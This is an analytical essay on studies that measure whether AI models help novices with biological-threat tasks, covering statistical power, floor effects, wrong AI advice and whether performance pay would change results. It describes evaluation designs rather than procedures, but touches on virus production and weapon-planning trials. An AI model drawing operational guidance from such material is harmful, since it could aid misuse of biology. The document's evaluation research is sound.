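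Marcus is right that the Bonferroni correction was too strict for this purpose. It is especially conservative when outcomes are correlated, as the accuracy and completeness of one person's answers probably are. OpenAI wrote that missing a danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm when researchers evaluate a model's risks, so the correction conflicted with its own priorities.

His other arguments are weaker. Marcus cites a colleague's observation that 9 of 10 comparisons of accuracy favoured GPT-4. He also notes that experts with the model led on all five tasks at the threshold of 8, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 32 if the tasks were like independent coin tosses. But the same 25 people in each group did all five tasks, so if random assignment happened to put better biologists in the AI-assisted group, that group would tend to lead on every task. Marcus also focused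 on the experts after seeing that their results were stronger than the students', and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to guard against that kind of selection.

Removing the correction can make a result statistically significant, but the estimated gains remain 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Assuming that the footnote refers to the experts, the standard deviation of their average scores must have been below about 1.9 points for the gain to be significant in OpenAI's one-sided test. If the standard deviation was close to that limit, the two-sided 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.2 to 1.9 points. A smaller standard deviation would give a narrower interval that might exclude zero.

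Marcus complained that OpenAI reported no p-value for the accuracy result. A p-value would have let readers judge whether the result would remain significant under a milder correction, such as one for two tests (one per cohort). OpenAI could also have avoided most of the dispute by naming total accuracy as its main outcome in advance.

### Sample size and effort in OpenAI's result

OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. With 25 people per group and a one-sided test at the 5% level, it had 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. After correction for 50 tests, the effect would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same power. If GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation, the study had about a 55% chance of finding a significant effect without the correction and less than 10% with it.

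OpenAI kept the sample small partly because every new participant learns something about creating biological threats. The same concern limits how far researchers can follow the usual advice to recruit more participants. Collecting more results from each person or naming a single main outcome would add statistical power without exposing more people to this information.

The sample size and the correction for 50 tests are enough to explain the null result for the experts. With a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, their gain had to reach about 1.7 points to be significant after the correction, and it was 0.88. Better incentives might have raised it that much, but OpenAI could have obtained a significant result from the same answers by testing only total accuracy.

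Low effort could more easily explain the students' result, because their gain was small as well as non-significant. If their scores varied about as much as the experts', OpenAI would have needed several hundred students per group to detect a gain of 0.25 points reliably. The students might have gained more if they had been more motivated or if the model had not refused their questions. In its next study, described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research version that did not refuse questions. It reported the results as pass rates, which do not show differences among people who fail.

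Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or a rival AI model, Kimi K3. Some plans scored zero, and the Beam group submitted fewer plans that scored above zero than the Kimi K3 group. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the sample was small, and comparing two models with each other cannot show whether either helps more than the internet alone, or by how much.

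## The 2025 laboratory trial and the reasons most participants failed

Active Site's laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 shows the clearest floor effect of any published uplift study. Only 9 of its 153 novices completed the core sequence of three tasks. The main outcome counts the other 144 equally as failures, although some left within two days and others got most of the way through. The trial's records are detailed enough to compare low effort with hard tasks, too little time, poor prompting and wrong advice from the AI as explanations for the low completion rate.

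### The tasks and the conditions

Most participants (81%) were undergraduates, and the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no procedure, so they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They first took a pipetting test. The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, with RNA measurement as an extra task near the end.

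The AI-assisted group used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Refusals are therefore less likely to explain the null result than they were in RAND's exercise.

Active Site wrote in its summary that it had deliberately made the conditions very challenging for novices. It attributed the low success rate to the difficulty of the tasks, the short time and the participants' inexperience, and did not mention motivation. On the second day, the organisers had to relax the pipetting standard for moving on to other tasks because so few participants were meeting it.

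### A floor the planners did not expect

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI-assisted group would complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power in a one-sided test.

| Task | Planned, internet-only | Actual, internet-only | Planned, AI-assisted | Actual, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
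| Growing cells | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Producing virus | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The shortfall came entirely from the second and third tasks. On the cell-growing task, the internet-only group did about as well as planned and the AI-assisted group did better. That task required participants to keep cells healthy through three rounds of growth, which is hard without regular care, so a general lack of effort should have lowered those scores too. Low effort could still have contributed if participants concentrated on the cells and gave up on the other tasks.

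The planners also expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, assuming a gain of 27 percentage points, but the AI-assisted group finished nearly 3 points behind on that task.

Outside forecasters made similar mistakes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, all of whom made their forecasts before they knew the results. The median forecast for the core sequence was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

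The virologists' forecasts suggest that people who do this work underestimate how hard it is for a beginner, though the virologists may have been picturing more determined beginners than the ones Active Site recruited. The superforecasters, however, expected a low base rate. Their median forecast for the internet-only group was 8%, close to the actual 6.6%.

The low base rate reduced the trial's statistical power, though by less than the gap between the expected and observed rates might suggest. The success rates assumed in planning correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.9. At the observed base rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 73% power to detect a similar odds ratio of 3, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

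The trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. Power would have been somewhat under 60% even if 18.8% of the internet-only group had succeeded, so the trial was never well suited to detecting a benefit of that size.

### What the finer measures found

The AI-assisted group did better on four of the five tasks, including pipetting, where 82% passed compared with 78% of the internet-only group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

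The AI-assisted group led on most tasks but finished behind on the core sequence, and the virus task results help to explain why. In the AI-assisted group, 14 people produced enough virus, compared with 9 in the internet-only group. The AI-assisted group lost that lead because of one task, DNA assembly, which only 4 of the 14 had also done correctly, compared with 5 of the 9.

Milestones, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance as a measure of partial progress, give a slightly more favourable picture of AI:

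- 75.3% of the AI-assisted group and 64.5% of the internet-only group reached the cell-growing milestone.
- For DNA assembly the figures were 28.6% and 23.7%, so the AI-assisted group was ahead at this point and fell behind only at the final standard.
- For measuring RNA they were 18.2% and 9.2%.
- For producing virus, both groups were at 13%.

The pattern is stronger when the tasks are divided into smaller steps. Hong and colleagues found that in 21 of 22 steps, all but the last step of DNA assembly, a larger share of the AI-assisted group than of the control group completed the step. (Active Site's summary divides the tasks differently and counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the 22 comparisons are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so a lead among people who start a task tends to persist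 through the later steps.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that combines all five tasks. It allows for differences in skill between participants and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. The model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

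The same statistical model gives a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because the model also uses results from tasks where the AI-assisted group was ahead, such as growing cells. Pooling results this way makes sense if AI helps with different laboratory tasks in similar ways, but it is less convincing here because the AI models had a particular weakness on one of the three core tasks. The pooled estimate is also post hoc, so it is best read as a reason to expect a modest benefit in the next trial.

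### How hard the participants worked

Participants attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, and a session counted only if they stayed for at least 90% of its four hours. This attendance is weaker evidence of motivation than it would be from unpaid volunteers, because Active Site paid by the hour, which gives people a reason to turn up whether or not they care about the tasks.

The bonus matters more, but its condition, "completion of the protocol", is ambiguous. Hong and colleagues use "the protocol" elsewhere to mean the plan of the whole study, and they count participants as having completed the intervention if they attended at least 35 sessions or passed all five tasks. The bonus therefore most likely rewarded people for staying to the end, whether or not they succeeded.

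The AI-assisted group's 23 prompts a day amount to about one every ten minutes, and the two groups rated their own effort similarly throughout. Average frustration ratings started at 5.1 in both groups and fell to 4.5 without AI and 4.1 with it. Participants may have been getting better at the work, or they may have stopped minding when it failed.

The 127 participants who took a reasoning test at the end of the trial averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the general population mean. Bored people tend to rush through abstract puzzles, so most of these participants were probably still willing to concentrate after eight weeks. Participants with higher scores were also more likely to succeed at growing cells, with an odds ratio of 1.91 for each standard deviation increase in score. But scores reflect effort as well as ability, and people who try hard at puzzles may also try hard at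 growing cells.

If effort were the main obstacle, the most active participants should have done best. The link between heavier AI use and success at growing cells was too uncertain to settle this, but searching YouTube came closer to predicting success. In the internet-only group, each standard deviation of additional YouTube searches was associated with 1.62 times the odds of success (interval 0.99 to 2.67). This is the best sign in the data that effort may have helped people without AI. But people who left early had less time both to search and to succeed, which would produce some association even if searching had no effect.

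There is also direct evidence that some participants did little. Twenty-five left early or fell short on attendance, including two in the AI-assisted group who withdrew within 48 hours without using the AI. In the same group, 17 of 77 people never requested materials for the DNA task. Only 13 people in the group fell short on attendance, so at least four of the 17 attended regularly. Participants could choose which tasks to attempt, so some of these people may have been working on their cells instead.

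The ban on studying outside sessions especially hindered the most motivated participants, because they could not go home and read about a problem they were stuck on.

Cheating, which could have shrunk the difference between the groups, looks like a minor factor. Only 4 of the 76 internet-only participants admitted to using AI during the study, and another 7 gave no answer. Excluding the 4 who admitted it changed none of the conclusions.

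### Growing cells: everyone against regular attenders

On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of AI-assisted participants in the full sample succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI (one-sided p = 0.059). Among the 64 people in each group who met the attendance standard, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This appears to be just what we would expect if the low-effort objection were right, since the benefit becomes statistically significant once the analysis leaves out people who did not fully take part.

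However, this comparison has the selection problem that comes with dropping disengaged participants. Poor attendance can be a result of failure as well as a cause, since someone whose cells have died four times may stop coming. The bias could run in either direction. If AI mainly kept able people interested, for example, the comparison would overstate its benefit.

The evidence is also weak. The risk ratio barely changed, from 1.25 in the full sample to 1.28 among regular attenders, because nearly all the participants excluded from the second analysis had failed, whichever group they were in. If two more of the 64 internet-only attenders had succeeded, the p-value would have been about 0.056.

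Counting only regular attenders did not similarly improve the AI-assisted group's results on the other tasks. The group's lead in producing virus stayed at about 6 percentage points, its lead in pipetting shrank from 4.2 to 3.1 points, and its deficit in assembling DNA grew slightly. Its lead in measuring RNA rose from 3.8 to 4.7 points, a change equivalent to less than one person. Poor attendance may have hidden a little of the benefit for growing cells, but there is no sign that it hid a benefit across the trial.

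### Wrong advice on the DNA task

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND offered the most detailed rival explanation after reviewing the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in 2026. They focused on an early part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments and a method for joining them. AI should be especially useful here because this part depends entirely on reading sequences and reasoning about them.

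The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI-assisted participants who requested any materials as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to assemble the DNA correctly, so hands-on skill looked like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, with the correct ones among them. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to identify the fragments each person used in their last attempt, and the results changed that interpretation.

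| Stage of the DNA task | AI-assisted participants remaining |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the correct fragments | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 (nearly half) carried out a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory. Among people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 succeeded, or 41%. Under the original count, the figure would have been 12 of 56, or 21%.

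Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate of how well the whole group could have done at the bench, because people who chose the wrong fragments might also have been clumsier. But if the 31 people with unworkable plans had been advised to use correct ones and had succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 AI-assisted participants (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18.4% of the internet-only group. A gap that large would probably have been statistically significant, even if no one had worked harder.

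The transcripts show that the AI models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also reported that the models often generated wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI-assisted participants seem to have noticed, since they became less convinced between the second week and the last that AI was helping them. Over the same period, people in the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

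Wrong advice and low effort partly overlap as explanations. AI-assisted participants could have compared answers from three companies' models, and their introductory training covered how to guard against AI errors. They could also check their products by sequencing, with results within a day. A more diligent participant might therefore have caught some of the mistakes. But a novice who learns that the product is wrong still has to work out why, and asking the same model again may produce another wrong answer.

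The counts also cover only the AI-assisted group, which limits their value as evidence about uplift. Internet-only participants may have chosen unworkable plans just as often. The counts can therefore explain why AI failed to help with this task, but they do not show that bad advice left people worse off than a search engine would have.

### Newer AI models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models recommend the correct fragments and joining method, and they are much less sensitive to badly written prompts. The researchers conclude that a future trial could find more uplift. Finding more uplift among similar participants on similar pay would be strong evidence against low effort as the main cause of the 2025 result.

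The improvement does not extend to every problem of this kind. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether AI models can design a complete DNA-assembly project. The strongest model it tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full procedure. Given ten attempts at each of these 50 tasks, it failed to solve 14. For the other 36, a novice would need some way to tell correct attempts from failed ones.

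The failures in that test resemble those in the trial. Of 142 designs that passed the automatic checks, 34 failed a closer review, most often because they gave no usable route from the supplied sequences to the finished product. But the trial's version of the task was simpler than real projects, so a model could do poorly on the benchmark and still give a participant everything needed for the trial.

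### Time, difficulty and prompting

The timetable alone could have kept scores low. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce virus. The measured period lasted about 53 days, and the internet-only group's median time to grow the cells was 45 days. That left a typical member little more than a week for virus production, however hard they worked. The AI-assisted group's median was 31 days, which left about three weeks. The extra time may explain why more of that group produced virus. A longer trial would probably raise both groups' scores and could narrow this part of the gap, because slower participants would have time to catch up.

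*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) argues that people have exaggerated the difficulty of laboratory work by lumping different skills together. It estimates that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision and in weeks without. Learning to run a whole procedure in order, or to recognise common problems such as contamination, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years.

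The trial fits this scale fairly well. In eight weeks of half-days, about four in five participants passed the pipetting test and more than half kept cells growing, but most could not complete tasks that combined many steps and required troubleshooting. The fit does not prove that difficulty caused the failures, because a person who loses interest will also pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. But it does mean that one should expect a low success rate even from beginners who were trying.

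The effect of poor prompting is harder to assess. Hong and colleagues suggest that getting the AI's best answers may have required more skill than people could learn from four hours of training and the trial itself, and METR suspects that many participants were slow to learn how to use it. On the DNA task, the 2025 models responded poorly to low-quality prompts, which supports this view because better prompts would sometimes have produced better answers.

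Results from the cell-growing task do not support this explanation. People who uploaded more images to the AI were no more likely to succeed. Participants with more prior experience of AI seemed, if anything, to benefit less from access to it, although that result could easily be due to chance. The explanation may apply to tasks in which the AI has to analyse a sequence but not to those in which it only has to explain a routine procedure.

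The explanations also predict different results if the trial is repeated with changes. More time should help both groups, while better models should help only the AI-assisted group. Training in prompting should also help only that group, and only if the models can produce better answers than participants got the first time. A bonus for success could help either group, depending on how many people had been putting in less effort than they could.

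### The Los Alamos pilot

In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure with bacteria, five of them using OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. On the second, four people with AI finished, compared with three without it. The final chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without.

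Before the second attempt, a specialist gave brief guidance to people who had got stuck. The pilot used the same volunteers and gave them no new incentive to try harder, but two more people in the internet-only group finished. Practice and the specialist's hints seem the most likely causes, though the pilot was too small to show how often they determine whether someone finishes.

Observers also saw AI hinder volunteers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that in early test runs, an AI model gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The model in the final version did not have that problem, but people complained that its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the experiment down. The delay would have been longest for conscientious volunteers who read every word.

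## Whether stronger motivation would change the results

Critics who want uplift studies to pay participants for results assume that pay would raise scores. When psychologists and economists have tested this assumption on ordinary exams and intelligence tests, payment has usually had little or no effect.

### Paying people to do better on tests

In a 2011 meta-analysis, the psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues pooled the results of experiments that offered people rewards for doing well on intelligence tests. They estimated that rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations on average, or nearly 10 IQ points. If that were right, many people who take a test for a flat fee would score far below their ability.

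The estimate relied partly on fraudulent work. One of the pooled studies, published in 1978 by the child psychologist Stephen Breuning, reported that prizes such as record albums and portable radios raised IQ scores. A journal retracted it in December 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), Duckworth and her coauthors repeated their analysis without it and then retracted their own paper in May 2025. The average effect was smaller but still statistically significant. However, all four of their tests now showed strong signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. After they adjusted for this bias, the effect was no longer significant. Rewards may still help, but the best-known evidence for a large effect has been retracted.

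Later research points to a smaller effect. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac concluded in 2022, from studies of adult volunteers, that effort affects IQ scores only slightly. Bates then ran two more experiments, with 500 and 1,237 participants. Paying participants raised the effort they reported, but effort had almost no causal effect on their scores. But people who are paid to try may feel obliged to say they tried. If payment raised reported effort more than actual effort, these experiments would understate the effect of actual effort.

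Other experiments have found that pay does raise scores. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) gave a 25-question mathematics test to 447 students in the United States and 280 in Shanghai. Just before the test, about half of the American students received $25 in cash and learned that they would lose $1 for every question they did not answer correctly. Half of the Shanghai students got a similar offer in their own currency. The American students with money at stake answered about 1.5 more questions correctly, a gain of 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. In Shanghai, the gain was at most 0.04 standard deviations and not significant. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in the published version, which covered four Shanghai schools instead of three.

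The researchers attribute this to the Shanghai students already trying hard. A ceiling effect seems less likely, because the largest gain in Shanghai was at the highest-scoring school, where a ceiling should have mattered most. The contrast suggests that a bonus helps only people who have been holding back. Like participants in uplift studies, the adults in Bates's research had volunteered, which may be why payment did so little for them.

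The weaker American students are a closer parallel to novices in a laboratory. Money led students of all abilities to attempt more questions, but it raised scores mainly among the stronger students. Students whose earlier results predicted a score below about 11 out of 25 gained 0.8 of a question, which could easily be chance, while the rest gained about 2.5. The weaker students had been holding back, but even when they tried harder, their scores stayed low because they did not understand the material. An uplift study could likewise find clear signs of low effort among participants who would have failed even if they had tried harder.

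Broader reviews of performance pay have found mixed results. Gneezy's review of experimental economics cites a survey of 74 studies in which the most common finding was that performance pay had no effect on average performance. Another survey found an improvement in about half of its studies. But pay can make scores less variable even when it doesn't change the average, which would help an uplift study. If a bonus reduced the standard deviation of scores by a fifth, the study would need about a third fewer participants to detect the same difference.

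The size of the payment also matters. In one experiment Gneezy describes, people paid a small amount for answering IQ questions did worse than people paid nothing. A small bonus could therefore leave participants in an uplift study less motivated than no bonus would.

### From short tests to weeks of work

If laboratory work responded to pay as the American students' performance in mathematics did, a bonus would still have left the Active Site trial underpowered. Suppose that participants succeed when a normally distributed latent score passes some threshold. Adding 0.2 standard deviations to everyone's score, as in the school experiment, would raise the base rate from 6.6% to about 9.6%, or from 5 successes in 76 to about 7. The trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds would rise from 36% to a little over 40%. To reach the base rate of 18.8% that the organisers had planned for, a bonus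 would have to add about 0.6 standard deviations, which is three times the gain in the school experiment and close to the estimate that Duckworth and her coauthors retracted.

But results from a short test may not apply to eight weeks of work. Gneezy and colleagues told students about the money only just before the test, so that it could not lead them to study more. Their experiment therefore measured only how hard students tried during the test. In a long trial, much of the benefit of motivation would come from learning between attempts, which a 25-minute test does not measure.

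Persistence also has more time to make a difference. Suppose a procedure has three stages, and each attempt at a stage has an independent 30% chance of success. A participant who makes up to three attempts at each stage completes the procedure 28% of the time. With up to five attempts, the success rate rises to 58%. A bonus that had little effect on a short test could have a large effect on a procedure like this if it persuaded people to make up to two more attempts at each stage.

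The school experiment provides slight evidence that motivation matters more as people tire. Money raised the share of questions that American students answered correctly by 3 percentage points in the first half of the test and by 8 in the second half, when students without money at stake were leaving many questions blank. If so, motivation could matter a great deal by the eighth week. However, the test lasted only 25 minutes, so it cannot show whether the effect keeps growing, and a bonus due in two months may be less motivating than cash on the desk.

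Study rules also limit what a bonus can change. Active Site's participants attended nearly every session and could not study at home, so a bonus could have changed only how they used their time in the laboratory. Very high stakes might even have made their performance worse, since Gneezy's review reports that such stakes can impair performance on tasks that need memory, creativity or motor dexterity, and laboratory work needs at least two of these.

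The research on tests therefore gives little support to the idea that pay would greatly change a trial's results, but it cannot rule this out for long projects. Uplift studies that found large benefits from AI are more direct evidence, because some used the pay arrangements that critics blame for null results.

### A large benefit without performance pay

The best counter-example to the low-effort objection is the study by Zhang and colleagues, a collaboration between the data company Scale AI and SecureBio. Ten people without a science background, with degrees in subjects such as English literature, film and creative writing, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than by random assignment. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding and design problems.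 Each worked either with or without AI, usually on a single task.

The study paid $28 an hour for written work and $50 an hour for coding. Most participants in the written tasks were staff with no performance incentive, and participants could end a task early if they felt they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. These conditions could easily have led to low effort. The internet-only scores were also close to the floor, at about 5% overall. Even so, AI raised accuracy to over 17%.

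Zhang and colleagues say this made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 3.5 times as high, a gain of about 12 percentage points.

| Task | Internet-only | AI-assisted | Gain in points | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
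| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

The virology test has the highest ratio in the table because so few answers were right without AI, although its gain is much smaller than the coding task's. A gain of 12 points gives a ratio of 3.4 when it starts from 5% but only 1.2 when it starts from 50%. A low baseline also makes the ratio very sensitive to motivation. If harder work had added 5 points to both groups' overall accuracy, the gain would still have been 12 points, but the ratio would have fallen from about 3.4 to 2.2.

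The base rate was low partly because questions that listed 4 to 10 statements were marked all-or-nothing. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get about 6% of the four-statement questions right and 0.1% of the ten-statement questions. An average of 5.1% could therefore come from people who knew very little or from people who barely tried. Zhang and colleagues also scored these tests by counting how many changes an answer needed to become correct. AI-assisted answers were still better at every checkpoint by this more forgiving measure, so the benefit does not depend on the strict marking.

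Experts' scores suggest that the internet-only novices could not have matched the novices with AI by working harder. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test, both below the novices with AI. If low effort explained the whole difference, well-motivated novices with a search engine would have had to outperform these experts. The comparison is imperfect because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half. The argument also doesn't work for a test of molecular biology, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

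### What the counter-example shows about effort

These results fit the model in which effort and AI are substitutes, because a participant with AI can get a good answer without much work. If so, performance pay might have reduced the measured benefit by making the internet-only group search harder. But participants could also have worked diligently for an hourly wage. In either case, flat pay and a low base rate were not enough to produce a null result.

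Participants may have done just as much of their own research on a typical question with AI as without it. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, which compares individual responses, found no significant difference in independent research between the two conditions. A larger share of participants showed signs of independent research at least once without AI (98.5%) than with it (72.7%), which could suggest that AI replaced some of their own work, but Zhang and colleagues warn against using these counts to compare the conditions.

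Both groups scored zero on one of the coding tasks, as the low-effort objection would predict. Those scores do not show whether AI was useless, participants gave up too early, or the task was too hard for them regardless of effort. This was a true floor effect, but the same study found large benefits on other tasks, so the objection can apply to some tasks in a study without applying to all of them.

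The AI-assisted group did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight sets of tasks, but not on Long-Form Virology. About 15 people spent up to 13 hours on that task, including two hours of reading. The internet-only group earned more than half of the available marks, so a floor effect cannot explain the result. This score also suggests that participants on hourly pay made a serious effort. Zhang and colleagues think the task left less for AI to do because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. AI might otherwise have helped most with finding that paper.

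The task's instructions also left out a section that accounted for 3 of the 10 marking criteria on the last part, so the researchers marked participants on the other seven. The AI-assisted group was ahead on one of the six parts and behind on three, but with so few participants, these differences may mean little. The task is still a useful example of a null result that neither a floor effect nor obvious idleness seems to explain.

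Zhang and colleagues' finding may not carry over to laboratory work, where a correct answer helps only if somebody acts on it. If AI helps more in the laboratory when participants try harder, hourly pay could hide a benefit there that it does not hide in written tasks.

### Planning trials by AI companies

Anthropic has found large benefits from AI in planning tasks, in trials with far fewer participants. The trials gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. For the 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired participants through SepalAI and Mercor, which recruit people for AI training and testing, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift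 trials* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies' safety practices.

With ten people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit from AI only if AI raises scores by about 1.3 standard deviations. Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4, an average score about 2.5 times as high with AI as without it, is therefore imprecise and might have been quite different with different participants. Still, the low-effort objection predicts that hired participants working to a short deadline will show little benefit from AI, and these participants showed a large one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the planning trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safety measures to that model.

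The Future of Life Institute's summary of Anthropic's trials covers recruitment, time limits and marking, but not how much participants earned or whether better plans earned more. If Anthropic paid for results, its trials might show what motivated people can do with AI, but if it paid a flat fee, they would be another case of a large benefit without performance pay. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it covered, so readers could not compare Anthropic's pay and results with another company's.

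In Anthropic's 2026 virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, the average scores were 0.27 without the model and 0.68 with its agentic version, which is also a ratio of about 2.5. The control group scored well above the floor, so its low score inflates the ratio less than a score of 5% would.

In the school experiment, cash raised American students' scores by about 6% of the available marks. The gap between the AI and internet-only groups in the Mythos Preview trial was 41% of the available credit, nearly seven times as large. A virology protocol is very different from a mathematics test, and motivation could matter more over two days than over 25 minutes. But for effort alone to explain the gap, pay would need to have a far larger effect than it had in the school experiment. There would also have to be a reason why the internet-only group tried so much less hard than the people with AI.

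### Varying pay and AI access together

Comparisons between studies can't show whether stronger motivation would change the results, because the studies differ in tasks, models and participants as well as pay. Zhang and colleagues varied AI access, but pay differed only between the two kinds of work. Gneezy and colleagues varied pay in an experiment that did not involve AI. A direct test would randomly assign participants to internet-only or AI-assisted work and to flat or performance pay, producing four groups.

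The flat-pay groups should receive about as much on average as the performance-pay groups. Otherwise, researchers couldn't separate the effect of higher pay from the effect of tying pay to performance. They should also tell participants the pay terms before work begins, because much of the benefit of a bonus in a long trial could come from how people plan their time.

The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is the uplift under performance pay minus the uplift under flat pay:

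interaction = (A₂ − I₂) − (A₁ − I₁)

Here A and I are the average results of the AI-assisted and internet-only groups, and 1 and 2 denote flat pay and performance pay. If AI raises success from 10% to 12% under flat pay and from 20% to 40% under performance pay, the interaction is 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points.

A positive interaction would support the low-effort objection, especially if performance pay also raised the internet-only group's scores. Earlier studies with flat pay would then probably have underestimated how much AI could help a determined person. A negative interaction would mean that flat pay had exaggerated uplift, as the substitutes model predicts. Null results from flat-pay studies would then be stronger evidence that AI gives determined people little help.

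Performance pay might instead raise both groups' scores equally. That would mean participants in earlier studies were holding back, as critics say, but that their low effort did not reduce the measured uplift in percentage points. Whether motivation changes uplift can also depend on the scale. In the earlier dilution example, uplift rises from 14 to 20 percentage points when everyone makes an effort, but the risk ratio stays at 2. Researchers should therefore choose the measure for judging the interaction before the study begins.

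No change in anyone's scores would be the hardest result to interpret. Everyone might already have been trying, or they might have tried harder for the money and still been unable to do the task, as happened with the weaker American students. The bonus might also have been too small or too distant to affect behaviour. Records of working time, attempts and prompts would help to separate these possibilities. If people on performance pay made more attempts but had no more success, lack of skill or the difficulty of the task would be the likelier obstacle. If their behaviour did not change, the experiment would not have tested the effect of effort.

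### Why the direct test needs so many people

An interaction is harder to detect than uplift because it combines the chance errors of four groups, each containing a quarter of the participants. With equal groups and similar variation, its standard error is twice that of the overall uplift. A study therefore needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the uplift, and 16 times as many to detect an interaction half that size. If 126 people are enough to detect an uplift of half a standard deviation, detecting an interaction of that size requires about 500 people, and detecting one of a quarter of a standard deviation requires about 2,000.

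The effect of stronger motivation on pass-or-fail results depends on which of the three models of low effort is correct. The calculations below reuse the made-up success rates from the earlier comparison of the models and assume, optimistically, that a bonus gets everyone to make a full effort.

| How low effort affects results | Uplift with flat pay | Uplift with performance pay | Interaction | Total participants for 80% power |
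|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps only people who make an effort | 2 points | 20 points | +18 points | 580 |
| 30% of participants make no attempt | 14 points | 20 points | +6 points | 6,300 |
| AI makes up for missing effort | 25 points | 20 points | −5 points | 9,000 |

Only the first case is at all practical to test, and even that would take nearly four times as many participants as the Active Site trial. It is also the case in which low effort hides the most of AI's benefit. A study with 600 participants could show whether that benefit depends strongly on effort, but it probably wouldn't detect milder distortions.

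Written tasks would allow a study with fewer participants, because each person could answer questions under all four conditions, much as Zhang and colleagues' ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. If people's scores in any two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, about 63 people would be enough to detect an interaction of half a standard deviation, instead of 500. However, participants might save their effort for the questions with a bonus, which would exaggerate the effect of performance pay. They might also learn something from AI that helps them later without it. The design is a poor fit for an eight-week laboratory course, because participants would no longer be novices after the first condition.

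Researchers could also begin by varying pay in an internet-only group. About 400 people would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. If performance pay had no effect, it would be harder to attribute the group's low scores to low effort. But this experiment could not rule out the complements model, because performance pay might still help people who can get more out of AI by persisting.

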